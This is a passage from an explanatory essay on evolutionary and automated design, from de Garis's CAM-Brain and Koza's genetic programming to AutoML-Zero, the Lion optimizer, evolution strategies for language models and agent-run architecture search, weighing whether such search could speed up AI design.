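A machine about 750 times as fast would have made the project about three times as fast. If people had specified some modules while the machine was evolving others, the gain would have been closer to twofold. De Garis and colleagues predicted that the bottleneck would become "human creativity lag". These estimates leave out the design of the whole brain, which the team considered the biggest challenge.

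*Hugo de Garis*, a profile from about 2000, describes the evaluator as the machine's main limitation, because users had to specify exactly which outputs a network should produce for given inputs. Specifying them is easy for a timer but much harder for a robot kitten that is supposed to be playful, since there is no single correct way to play.

The CAM-Brain Machine could evolve a circuit in seconds only if the circuits could be tested as fast as the machine ran, and even walking was hard to score that quickly. *Building Artificial Brains* (McLennan, 1999), a student review of the project, explains that the group could not evolve movements on a real robot because the tests would take far too long. At ten seconds each, 60,000 tests would take a week. The group turned to simulation, but an ordinary computer could not simulate the full kitten fast enough. They settled for a crude model made of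 blocks and set approximate starting values by hand.

### What the project delivered

According to de Garis and Korkin, Genobyte built four machines, and researchers started using the first in December 1999. The original design could support about 38 million neurons, and a later version about 75 million. Both were far below a billion, but enormous for the time. De Garis, De Penning and colleagues wrote in *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (2001) that the individual modules would have to evolve well enough before anyone could combine them into a brain.

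The project ended before that could happen. De Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. In an account that the writer Damien Broderick reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (2002), de Garis recalled that the first building had poor cooling and that the power often failed when someone turned the machine on. Starlab did not pay the full price, so the machine's designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab then went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for only about a month, though it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

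De Garis set a modest test for the robot kitten. He told Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, that it would be a success if it could amuse an average person for half an hour. The project ran out of money before the robot could be tested, so its collapse is not evidence that the idea was wrong. But the central claim, that people could assemble a useful brain from thousands of circuits they did not understand, remained untested.

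### NASA's antenna

NASA used evolution on a much smaller problem, designing an antenna for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, and the resulting hardware flew. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes the team's two evolutionary algorithms. One evolved tree-shaped programs that built an antenna step by step, as in genetic programming, and the other evolved lists of numbers that determined the antenna's shape.

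The evaluator simulated how each antenna would send and receive radio waves and scored the result against the mission's requirements. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm and tested them. Both outperformed the antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues note that the contractor's antenna was a quadrifilar helix, a standard type with four wires wound into a spiral.

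NASA then changed the satellites' planned orbit, which changed what the antenna had to do. A human designer might have had to start over. The evolutionary algorithms needed only minimal changes, mostly to their fitness functions, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA technical brief. The team had new designs in less than a month, and the satellites launched with one of them on March 22, 2006.

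The team succeeded mainly because it could trust its evaluator. Physicists understand radio waves well enough to predict how a bent wire will behave before anyone makes it. The search could therefore try large numbers of shapes on a computer, and a good score in simulation usually meant a good antenna in the laboratory. By contrast, no simulation reproduced the behavior of Thompson's circuit.

The antenna was also easy to copy. Its performance depended mainly on its shape, which a workshop could reproduce for all three satellites, and not on tiny flaws in one piece of metal. It was a single part, so nobody had to work out how it would interact with thousands of other evolved parts. The mission's engineers had already written down what it needed to do and had their usual tests for whether it was fit to fly.

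This is good evidence that search can beat a competent human design, but weaker evidence that search can work without human understanding. Nobody had to explain why the antenna's bends worked, but the simulator relied on more than a century of work on electromagnetism. The team used that knowledge to test designs, whereas an engineer would have used it to choose them.

### Machine-designed chips since 2023

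Radio chips are a natural next step from antennas, because the shapes of their metal parts largely determine how they behave. Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, published a method for designing such parts in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (2024). Engineers normally start from a familiar shape and adjust it, but this method can search through almost any pattern of metal. Full simulations are slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the results, which cut the design time to minutes.

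The patterns look random. When Princeton announced the work in 2025, Kaushik Sengupta, who led it, said that people could not really understand the designs, but that the designs could work better than conventional ones. He also said that human designers still had to correct some of the system's mistakes. As with the antenna, researchers could test the designs using well-understood physics, even though the designs themselves were hard to explain.

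Processors have turned out differently. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences generated a processor's logic in five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The manufactured chip ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel processor from 1991. They found that the design had a control unit and an arithmetic unit, a basic division engineers have used since the 1940s. In 2025 the group reported a successor comparable to a processor core that the chip company Arm introduced in 2012.

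Language models can now also do much of the ordinary engineering. Verkor, a chip-design start-up, reported in 2026 that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The agent wrote its design in a standard hardware language that engineers can read, so it automated human methods more than it departed from them. Verkor had tested the processor in simulation but had not manufactured it.

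Manufacturing is much slower than any of these searches. A factory typically needs months to turn a finished design into chips. If that takes three months, cutting the design time from 12 hours to nothing would shorten the whole cycle by less than 1 percent.

Designers can avoid some of this delay by testing many versions in simulation and manufacturing only the best. This works well for digital chips, whose design rules make simulations reliable, but badly for a circuit like Thompson's. A simulated chip also can't speed up the computers running the search. A design loop that relied on better chips to run faster would have to wait for each new chip to be manufactured, even if nobody had to understand or approve the design.

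## John Koza's genetic programming and its returns to computing power

John Koza's group at Stanford tested its circuits in simulation, so it didn't have to wait for a factory to make them. Between 1987 and 2002 the group used five computer systems, each several times as powerful as the last, and counted the successful designs each one produced. The counts give a rough measure of how much extra computing power helps a design loop once people have started it.

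### Growing a circuit from a stub

Genetic programming breeds trees, which have no closed loops, but a working circuit needs them. Koza's group therefore evolved programs that build circuits, an approach called developmental genetic programming. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues start from a stub called the embryo, which has an input, an output, a few fixed resistors and one or more plain wires that the program can change.

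Some functions in the program turn a wire into a component, such as a capacitor, and a small calculation inside the program sets the component's value. Other functions change the layout. For example, the "series" function adds an identical copy of a resistor and a new wire, and later functions can change all three parts. Growth stops wherever the program reaches an "end" function.

One of the group's problems was to design a lowpass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. This filter had to pass everything below 1,000 Hz and block everything above 2,000 Hz, using only capacitors and inductors (coils that resist rapid changes in current). To evaluate each circuit, the group used SPICE, a standard circuit simulator with 217,000 lines of code, to calculate its output at 101 frequencies. The target was 1 volt at the low frequencies and 0 volts at the high ones,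 and the five frequencies in between did not count.

The fitness score was the sum of the errors, with any error outside the permitted tolerance multiplied by ten. At a low frequency, an output of 0.98 volts added 0.02 to the score. An output of 0.96 volts was out of tolerance, so its error of 0.04 added 0.4.

The population was 640,000 circuits, with 10,000 on each of 64 processors. After every generation, each processor sent some of its fitter circuits to its four neighbors. SPICE could not simulate most of the initial random circuits, and these received a huge penalty. In generation 32 of one run, after about 21 million candidates, a circuit met the specification at all 101 frequencies. Its errors added up to 0.0078 volts, an average of less than a ten-thousandth of a volt per frequency.

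Koza reports that the best random circuit for this problem had one working component, a capacitor that drained some of the high frequencies to ground. The final circuit had seven such capacitors alternating with inductors in a ladder, a design that George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph had patented in 1917. The lone capacitor was a poor filter, but it scored better than no filter, so evolution could build on it.

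The group then changed only the fitness measure, so that it rewarded a highpass filter instead of a lowpass one. The new run swapped the roles of the capacitors and inductors, just as an engineer would. The same method produced an amplifier, a square-root circuit with 36 transistors, and a circuit that steered a simulated robot to its destination in a time within 1.5 percent of the shortest possible. The robot sometimes had to veer away from its target first, a tactic that nothing in the fitness measure suggested.

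For industrial controllers, the evolved program is the controller itself, a combination of standard signal-processing operations. The most common type, called PID, responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. In 2002 the group evolved better rules for setting the strength of these three responses. It also evolved some controllers of other types that outperformed conventionally tuned ones. A single US patent covers both the rules and the new controllers. According to Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built an Invention Machine*, the examiner did not know a computer had produced them.

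### What counts as human-competitive

Koza calls a machine-made result human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria:

1. It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
2. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new when it was published.
3. It equals or beats a result in an archive that a recognized panel of experts maintains.
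4. It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it was made.
5. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better.
6. It equals or beats something that its field considered an achievement when it was first discovered.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
8. It wins or holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs they wrote.

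Several of these criteria are easier to meet than the term "human-competitive" implies. Koza's list includes a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. A result can also qualify by matching one that was impressive decades ago.

By 2003 Koza had counted 36 human-competitive results, according to the abstract of the talk *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*. Of these, 21 reproduced what patented inventions did. In Koza's judgment, 11 of the 21 were close enough to infringe the patent and 10 did the same job without infringing. Four of the 21 matched a whole category of inventions with hundreds of patents, such as amplifiers. Two more of the 36 results were the new controller inventions.

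The 2010 list has 76 results from many research groups, and 31 of them involve patents: 29 that matched existing inventions and the same two new ones. Koza looked closely at six circuits patented in 2000 or 2001 and six patented lens systems. Only one evolved design in each set infringed. The other ten either used the inventor's principle in a different structure or solved the problem another way.

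The non-infringing designs are better evidence that search went beyond what people had thought of, since a patent is only one solution among many. But reinventing something is easier than inventing it, because someone who starts from an existing patent knows that the problem is worth solving, that it has a solution, and roughly which components will be enough. The 1917 filter was also a textbook design by the time Koza's group evolved it. Most of this objection doesn't apply to the two controller inventions, but they are two of 76 results.

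### Nineteen times the computing for each step

Koza sorted the group's results by the computer system that produced them. The table gives computing power relative to the first machine.

| System | Period | Relative power | Human-competitive results | Most advanced kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Human-competitive, but unrelated to patents |
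| 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | 20th-century patented inventions |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits with their physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | 21st-century patented inventions |
| The same machine, on runs of about 29 days | 2002 | 130,660 | Not listed separately | Patentable new inventions |

The final row counts a longer run as extra computing power. The run lasted 28.8 days, about 8.5 times the usual 3.4 days, so Koza's figure of 9.3 times is slightly too high. Correcting it would lower the total to about 118,000, which makes little difference to the overall result.

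Koza describes the progression as five kinds of result: toy problems, human-competitive results unrelated to patents, 20th-century patents, 21st-century patents and new inventions. Each of the four steps between them took about 19 times as much computing power on average, but the steps varied widely. Going from toy problems to the first human-competitive results took 9 times as much, and going from 20th-century to 21st-century patents took 69 times as much.

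When each step takes 19 times as much computing as the one before, a fixed amount of additional computing produces less and less progress. If one unit of computing is enough for toy problems, the next steps need 19, 361 and about 6,900 units. Progress can still be steady if computing power keeps multiplying. If it doubles every 18 months, as Koza assumed, each step takes a little over six years. The group went faster by buying more processors. Doubling alone would have increased its computing power only about a thousandfold in 15 years.

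These returns would not make a design loop accelerate on its own, because the filters and amplifiers improved neither the group's computers nor its search method.

The figure of 19 is very rough. The five categories are Koza's, and nothing shows that the steps between them are equal. A circuit patented in 2001 is not necessarily harder to evolve than one patented in 1925. Koza also cautions that cycles on different machines are hard to compare and that the simulators used most of the computer time.

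People also improved the method between machines, which makes computing power look more effective than it was. But the results could also understate its effect. Koza, Jones and colleagues report in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* that all 11 full runs on the six recent circuits succeeded, so the searches may have used more computing than they needed.

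### What people still supplied

For each circuit, people made the five decisions that any run of genetic programming requires and also chose the embryo and the overall structure of the programs. For the lowpass filter, these choices included which components the search would use (capacitors and inductors) and which frequencies mattered.

Koza and colleagues emphasize that they gave the search no theory of filters and not even Kirchhoff's laws, the basic rules for currents and voltages. The functions that built the circuits contained no such theory, but SPICE uses it to calculate how circuits behave. People's understanding therefore went into the evaluator, as it did with NASA's antenna.

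The human contribution grew when the group tried to design a commercial-quality amplifier. Earlier fitness measures had rarely combined as many as four requirements. This one combined 16, and measuring them took five different simulated test setups. Koza and colleagues point out that if all requirements counted equally, a plain wire would score very well because it adds no distortion or unwanted voltage, even though it doesn't amplify anything. Almost any change to the wire would worsen its score, so the search could get stuck there. To prevent this, they gave a large reward for even a little amplification.

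They also supplied engineering knowledge that they had deliberately withheld before. Every candidate started with a differential pair, a standard input stage for amplifiers. The functions could insert ready-made groups of transistors, and circuits that drew far too much current received a severe penalty. Two runs each produced an amplifier that missed only one specification. The first amplifier drew too much current from its power supply, and the second had an input current of 112 nanoamperes when the limit was 80.

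The group also had to choose which problems to work on, and existing patents were a convenient source of ones that somebody had already considered worth solving. According to Popular Science's 2006 profile, Koza next wanted to produce an invention that would succeed commercially, and would have to work out personally what people needed.

### Koza's forecast and the prizes that followed

In 2010 Koza predicted that human-competitive results would come in "an increasing flow" and become more intricate as computing power grew. The runs on the six recent circuits had each taken 80 hours. With computing power doubling every 18 months, the same work would take 48 minutes after ten years and about 29 seconds after twenty (Koza wrote 48 seconds, but 0.01 percent of 80 hours is 29 seconds).

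Researchers have continued to produce human-competitive results. Since 2004, an annual competition called the Humies has given cash prizes for such results from any kind of evolutionary computation, according to the organizers' page *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*. In *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners*, Kannappan, Spector and colleagues say that evolutionary methods now solve substantially more complex problems, which they attribute to better techniques.

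Recent winners cover a wide range of problems. *Humies Awards* (2024), from GECCO, the conference that hosts the competition, lists a gold award for evolved programs that pick out structures in biomedical images and produce explanations of how they do it, and a bronze for a method of placing large blocks on a computer chip. A 2025 bronze was for research on electrical stimulation in cochlear implants.

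Language models have started to supply the variation in some evolutionary systems. LLaMEA, which won the 2025 Humies silver award, uses a language model to write new search algorithms. The 2026 finalists included ShinkaEvolve, which also uses language models to write variations, and a more traditional project that evolved circuits for quantum computers. Faster processors alone do not explain the results of systems like LLaMEA and ShinkaEvolve, because the language models add knowledge from human writing and code.

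The prizes show that results kept coming, but not that their number grew, since a competition with a few awards a year would look much the same either way. Koza's scaling pattern implies that results should also have moved up a category with each 19-fold increase in computing power. Doubling every 18 months for sixteen years gives a 1,600-fold increase, enough to move up two or three more categories. The scale has no category above patentable inventions, so it cannot show whether the field did so. Commercial success would be a reasonable next category, but the prize lists do not measure it.

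### Testing takes most of the work

Extra computing power may not lead to harder designs, partly because realistic tests use it up. For the lens system that Popular Science describes, the computer generated 75,000 random designs and evolved them for 295 generations, or about 22 million simulated lenses. The result had a field of view 10 degrees wider than that of the competing patented lens. Such runs took from a day to a month on Koza's 1,000 computers, and electricity cost more than $3,000 a month.

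A commercial circuit also has to work under many conditions. Koza and colleagues give the example of a circuit that must operate from −40°C to 105°C, with a weak or strong power supply, and with components slightly off their nominal values. Testing every combination of three temperatures, three supply voltages and three sets of component values takes 27 simulations instead of one. That is more than the 19-fold increase required for an average step in Koza's progression, yet the circuit is no more sophisticated.

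### Why programs bloat

Evolved programs also accumulate code that does nothing. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) compared whole programs with simplified versions without the parts that had little or no effect. Over 100 generations, the whole programs grew quickly, while the simplified versions grew much more slowly.

William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London who co-wrote the standard textbook, let evolution run far longer than usual to see where this growth leads. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), he evolved programs for a small logic problem with six inputs. Two of the inputs form an address, and the program must output whichever of the other four the address selects. The inputs have only 64 possible combinations, so the evaluator can test them all.

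In a typical run with 500 programs, every program had a perfect score by generation 312, but the programs kept growing. At generation 400, one typical program had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the largest program had 328,723 instructions, while the working code in the entire population occupied 721 positions.

Useless code spreads because it protects useful code from crossover. Two programs could have the same 111 working instructions, but one might have 1,110 instructions in total and the other 15,495. A random cut would hit working code 10 percent of the time in the shorter program and 0.7 percent of the time in the longer one. The longer program is no better at the task, but its offspring are much less likely to be broken. Selection removes the broken offspring, which come mostly from smaller parents, so the average program size rises.

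This suggests a natural limit on program size. Once programs are so large that crossover damages less than one offspring per generation, extra size no longer brings an advantage and the average size drifts up and down. Langdon estimates the limit by multiplying the population by the size of the working code, which gives roughly 250,000 instructions for 500 programs with about 500 working instructions each. To test this, Langdon ran populations of 50 for up to 100,000 generations. The estimated limit was about 25,000 instructions and the typical average was 42,507, though some individual programs passed 100 million.

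Good software can avoid most of the wasted computation by skipping code whose result cannot have changed. But neither this nor a cap on program size makes the useless code improve the design.

### Changes that never reach the output

A harder problem affects even code that runs and produces values. Computation loses information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 equal 8, and later steps receive only the 8. The loss is total when a program multiplies by zero. In the expression (*a* + *b*) × *c*, changing *a* from 3 to 300 does not change the result on any test where *c* is zero.

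In a deep program, a change affects the final output only if it survives every operation in between. Suppose each level wipes out a quarter of the changes that reach it. About 24 percent of changes would survive five levels, but only 0.3 percent would survive twenty. The evaluator scores only the final output, so a promising change that is lost along the way doesn't affect the program's score.

In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured the effect in programs that calculate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. He evolved ten large programs for 1,000 generations each. At each of their 487,186 positions, on each of 20 tests, he replaced the calculated value with a random number and checked the final output.

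Across 9.7 million disruptions, 99.7 percent of the outputs did not change. Adding 1 to a value had nearly the same effect as replacing it with a random number. The chance that a disruption survived fell exponentially with depth, dropping a hundredfold every 14 to 23 levels. In most of the programs, nearly all the positions that mattered were within eight levels of the output.

Multiplication by zero stopped about a fifth of the disruptions that disappeared at the same point on every test. The rest disappeared at a function that looks up the program's earlier answers. That function returns the same default value for every invalid position, so changing one invalid position to another does not affect its output.

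Langdon's preliminary runs also give a little evidence about returns to computing power. With a population of 2,000, only 1.3 percent of runs solved the Fibonacci problem within 50 generations. With a population of 50,000, about 47 percent did. These runs were 25 times as large, so counting failed runs, the larger population needed about two-thirds as much testing per success. Most of the improvement came from doing more testing, and a modest part came from doing it in one large population.

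The robustness of these programs does not prove that deep programs have stopped improving. Half of the ten already had perfect scores, as did the logic programs from 2017, so they could not improve further. *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022) provides a better test because its programs had to approximate a curve and could keep getting closer to it. Evolution ran for up to a million generations and produced programs with more than 2 billion instructions. The programs continued to improve, but their depth limited how much. The server performed the equivalent of up to 1.1 trillion program operations per second, so a shortage of computing power was not the main obstacle.

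The limit depends partly on how programs are structured. Langdon evolved programs that were lists of instructions instead of trees in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026). Most instructions moved information around without losing any, and runs of up to 100,000 generations typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages. The long programs were still robust to most changes.

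Another way around the problem is to build a system from many shallow programs and test each one separately, so that the effect of a change passes through only a few steps before it reaches the output. Software companies test their modules individually for a similar reason. But someone has to decide what the modules are and what each should do, and de Garis expected that work to take a team years.

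### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics argue more generally against automated search, based on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem averages performance over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of designs, with equal weight on each. On that average, any two search methods that never test the same design twice perform equally well after the same number of tests, so an evolutionary algorithm does no better than picking designs at random.

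For example, suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible assignments of scores. If a search tests A and finds that it scores 1, four assignments remain. B and C each score 1 in two of them. The result for A therefore provides no information about which design to test next, and no rule for choosing can help.

Real design problems are very different from this average. In most of the possible assignments, scores are scattered without any pattern, so a design's score doesn't help predict the scores of similar designs. In a filter, a slight change to a capacitor usually changes the output slightly, and one capacitor does part of the job of seven. Evolution can exploit such patterns. The theorem also applies to human engineers, whose methods would be no better than random guessing if every assignment were equally likely. It therefore gives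 no reason to expect people to outperform automated search, or automated search to outperform people.

The theorem does rule out a search method that is best for every possible problem. A program that improves its own search method can only become better at some kinds of problem, and the improvement matters for AI only if designing better AI is one of them. The theorem also covers only the number of tests, not how long they take. A computer can test millions of filter designs in the time an engineer needs to test a few, but a single test of a new learning algorithm may involve training an entire neural network.

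## Evolving learning algorithms, and the cost of repeating natural evolution

Researchers can reduce the computation such tests need by using smaller problems. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested whether evolution could produce machine learning from almost nothing. They used problems so small that a single processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 learning algorithms a second.

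### AutoML-Zero

Each candidate was a program with three functions. Setup ran once and could put starting values in memory. Predict received an example, such as a small image, and produced an answer. Learn then received the correct answer and could change the values in memory. The evaluator alternated Predict and Learn over a set of training examples, then ran Predict alone on new examples and measured its accuracy. All three functions started out empty.

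The programs could use 65 operations, including addition, sine and matrix multiplication. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. In each cycle, the computer deleted the oldest program, drew about ten others at random, copied the best of them and mutated the copy. The search did not use crossover, which had not helped in early trials.

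In the main experiments, the programs had to tell two classes of tiny photographs apart. A blog post by Real and Liang (2020), also titled *AutoML-Zero*, describes the order in which techniques appeared. Linear models, which multiply each input by a number called a weight and add up the results, came first. Gradient descent, the standard way to adjust the weights so that errors shrink, came next. A corrected version soon replaced the flawed first one, and further improvements followed. The best final program added random noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs by one another, kept its adjustments to a standard size and combined the weights from every stage of training.

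Researchers already knew all these techniques. The program classified 84.1 percent of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for a simple two-layer neural network and 77.7 percent for a linear model.

The rarer good programs were, the more evolution outperformed random search. In the easiest problem, a simple linear relationship, about one random program in 10 million was good enough, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. Real and Liang report that evolution can be "tens of thousands of times faster" when good programs are as rare as one in 10¹².

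Evolution can be much faster than random search because it keeps partial successes. Suppose a program needs two parts, and a random change has a one-in-a-million chance of producing each. Random search has to find both at once, which takes about 10¹² attempts. If the first part improves the score by itself, evolution can keep it and then search for the second, which takes about two million attempts in total. Evolution loses this advantage if neither part helps without the other.

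People still did a lot to shape the results. The most striking result was that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the method for calculating gradients in a network with several layers. Real and colleagues obtained it in a separate experiment, where they allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each function in advance. Adapting evolved programs to new tasks also took time-consuming manual analysis. Real and Liang acknowledged that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". As in ordinary genetic programming, the evolved programs did not improve the search itself.

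### Neural architecture search

Most earlier work on automated AI design searched a much narrower space. Neural architecture search looks for the best way to combine layers that people have already designed. The first methods trained every candidate network in full, which took thousands of GPU days (one GPU day is a single graphics processor running for a day). Later methods let all the candidates share one set of weights, which cut the computation to roughly that of training a single network.

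Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the sophisticated search methods contributed. They gave random search about as much computing as a leading method called DARTS and dropped weak candidates early. On a standard image benchmark, random search found a network with an error rate of 2.85 percent, compared with a published 2.89 percent for ENAS, another leading method. The two methods were also nearly equal on a language benchmark.

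DARTS still did better than this simple version. When Li and Talwalkar let random search share weights too, it roughly matched DARTS on images and set a record for automated search on the language benchmark. They also checked 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Random search can do this well only if good designs are common in the space, and they were common because people had chosen the layers carefully. Much of the success of the automatically discovered architectures that Clune cited in 2019 therefore came from human design. Good designs were much rarer in AutoML-Zero's space, so the search method mattered far more.

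### Lion, an optimizer that people simplified

An optimizer is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Google team used evolution to find a new one. The team started the population from AdamW, the standard human-designed optimizer, instead of from empty programs. A random search through 2 million programs had found nothing close to AdamW.

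Each test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, and the whole project used about 3,000 chip-days. The small test problems were also misleading. As a search went on, scores on them kept rising while performance on problems about 500 times larger began to fall. This decline began early in half of 50 searches. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on larger and larger problems and kept only those that still beat the existing optimizer.

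The winning program needed simplifying. Software removed the instructions that had no effect on the output, and people then deleted two more steps after finding that quality did not drop without them. They also noticed that three instructions squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which only determines whether the number is positive or negative. The simplified optimizer, Lion, uses a weighted average of past and present gradients to determine whether each weight should go up or down, then changes every weight by the same amount. It also includes AdamW's standard correction for large weights.

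Lion cut the computing needed to train some image models to as little as a fifth, and Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search ads. Lion was less useful for large language models. In the biggest language test, with models of up to 7.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), it made no difference to how well they predicted text, although average scores on other tasks rose by up to one point.

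*OPTScientist* (2026) has AI agents search for new optimizers within a purpose-built programming language, explaining that unrestricted code search tends to produce invalid programs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, cautions that an optimizer discovered on small models may not work as well in full-scale training. If small tests don't predict large results, each round of an AI design loop has to wait for a large training run, which slows the loop.

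### Evolving the weights of a language model

Since 2025 researchers have also applied an evolutionary algorithm called an evolution strategy to large language models. It leaves the model's design alone and varies its weights. The computer makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then updates the original:

new weights = old weights + *α* × average of (*z* × noise)

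Here *z* is how far a copy's score was above or below average, and *α* sets the size of the step. The update moves the weights toward the noise of copies that did well and away from the noise of copies that did badly.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to models with up to 8 billion parameters. It needed only 30 copies of a model, whereas earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for models a thousandth of that size. On Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 8 percent to 61 percent. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, raised it to 51 percent.

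The model had already learned most of what it needed from text, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites research suggesting that relatively few directions of change matter much at this stage. A population of 30 could therefore be enough, though it would be far too small if all 8 billion parameters had to be adjusted separately.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got less impressive results in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They tested two smaller models on four tasks, and GRPO beat the evolution strategy in seven of the eight comparisons. When they trained a model on Countdown with an evolution strategy, its accuracy on an unrelated reasoning test gradually fell by about 10 percent from its best level. Its weights also moved about a thousand times as far as they did under GRPO.

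Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, replied that the likely cause of the forgetting was overfitting to small training sets. Abdi and colleagues had used 200 examples per task. Ba and colleagues found that most of the movement in the weights had little effect and that models largely kept their earlier abilities under suitable settings. In their tests, GRPO brought larger gains when a model had one try at each problem, while the evolution strategy did better when the model had 16 or 32 tries and only one had to be right. These results show that forgetting is avoidable, but they don't support the original claim that the evolution strategy clearly beats GRPO.

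Training a language model from scratch this way takes much more compute. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues trained a small one in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), using a population of 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a model with a different architecture trained with backpropagation, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours to train. A follow-up, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), made the method more efficient.

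Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, if the noise is small enough, the update approaches the gradient as the number of parameters grows. Under those conditions, evolution uses a lot of computation to estimate what backpropagation calculates directly. It remains useful for systems that backpropagation can't handle, such as the small model in this experiment, which used only whole numbers.

### Agents that search for architectures

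Language models can also propose the designs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, a system in which AI agents suggest a new architecture, write the code, train the network and analyze the result before the next attempt. The agents worked on linear attention, a family of designs that handle long texts with less computation than the standard transformer. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design, took about 20,000 GPU-hours and tested fewer designs at each larger size.

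| Model size (parameters) | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| 340 million | About 150 | 105 beat the best existing designs |
| 1.3 billion | 5 | 4 beat Mamba2, the strongest human design tested |

At the largest size, the best design's average accuracy was 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet's, and Mamba2's was 0.34 points above DeltaNet's. Some of these small gaps may be noise, because Gated DeltaNet, which people had designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same test.

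The number of successful designs grew roughly in proportion to the number of experiments. This return was steadier than in Koza's record, where each step took about 19 times as much computing as the last, but Xu and colleagues measured something easier to achieve. They counted designs that passed a fixed standard, not how much better each was than the one before. The search also drew heavily on human work, since about half of the agents' design ideas came from a library distilled from about 100 research papers.

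*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extended the approach to training data and training algorithms. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) reported a search that evaluated only 63 candidates. At 150 million parameters, its best design raised accuracy on retrieval tasks from 29 to 50 percent, but accuracy on common-sense reasoning barely changed (44.5 to 44.6 percent). The design still performed well at 1.3 billion parameters.

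No leading AI model is known to depend on an architecture or optimizer discovered by automated search. People designed the transformer architecture and the AdamW optimizer. A small exception is Swish, a mathematical function used in many openly available language models. Google researchers found it by automated search in 2017, although others had already proposed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about how they build their current models, so search may have contributed more than outsiders know.

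### Natural evolution as evidence

Chalmers argued that people should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution already has. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that he had overlooked an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on one Earth-like planet in ten or on one in ten trillion, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Knowing that it evolved on Earth therefore gives us little evidence, by itself, of how hard that was.

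Shulman and Bostrom looked at several ways to rescue the argument. One relies on theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Some of these theories favor hypotheses with more observers, which would make it more likely that intelligence evolves easily. Others do not, and philosophers still disagree about which to accept.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits, offers more concrete evidence. Octopuses are good at solving problems, yet their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, when nervous systems were still simple. People would exist even if octopuses were stupid, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopuses' intelligence. Their intelligence suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to problem-solving is not wildly improbable. It isn't evidence about earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells, or about human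 language, which no other lineage has developed.

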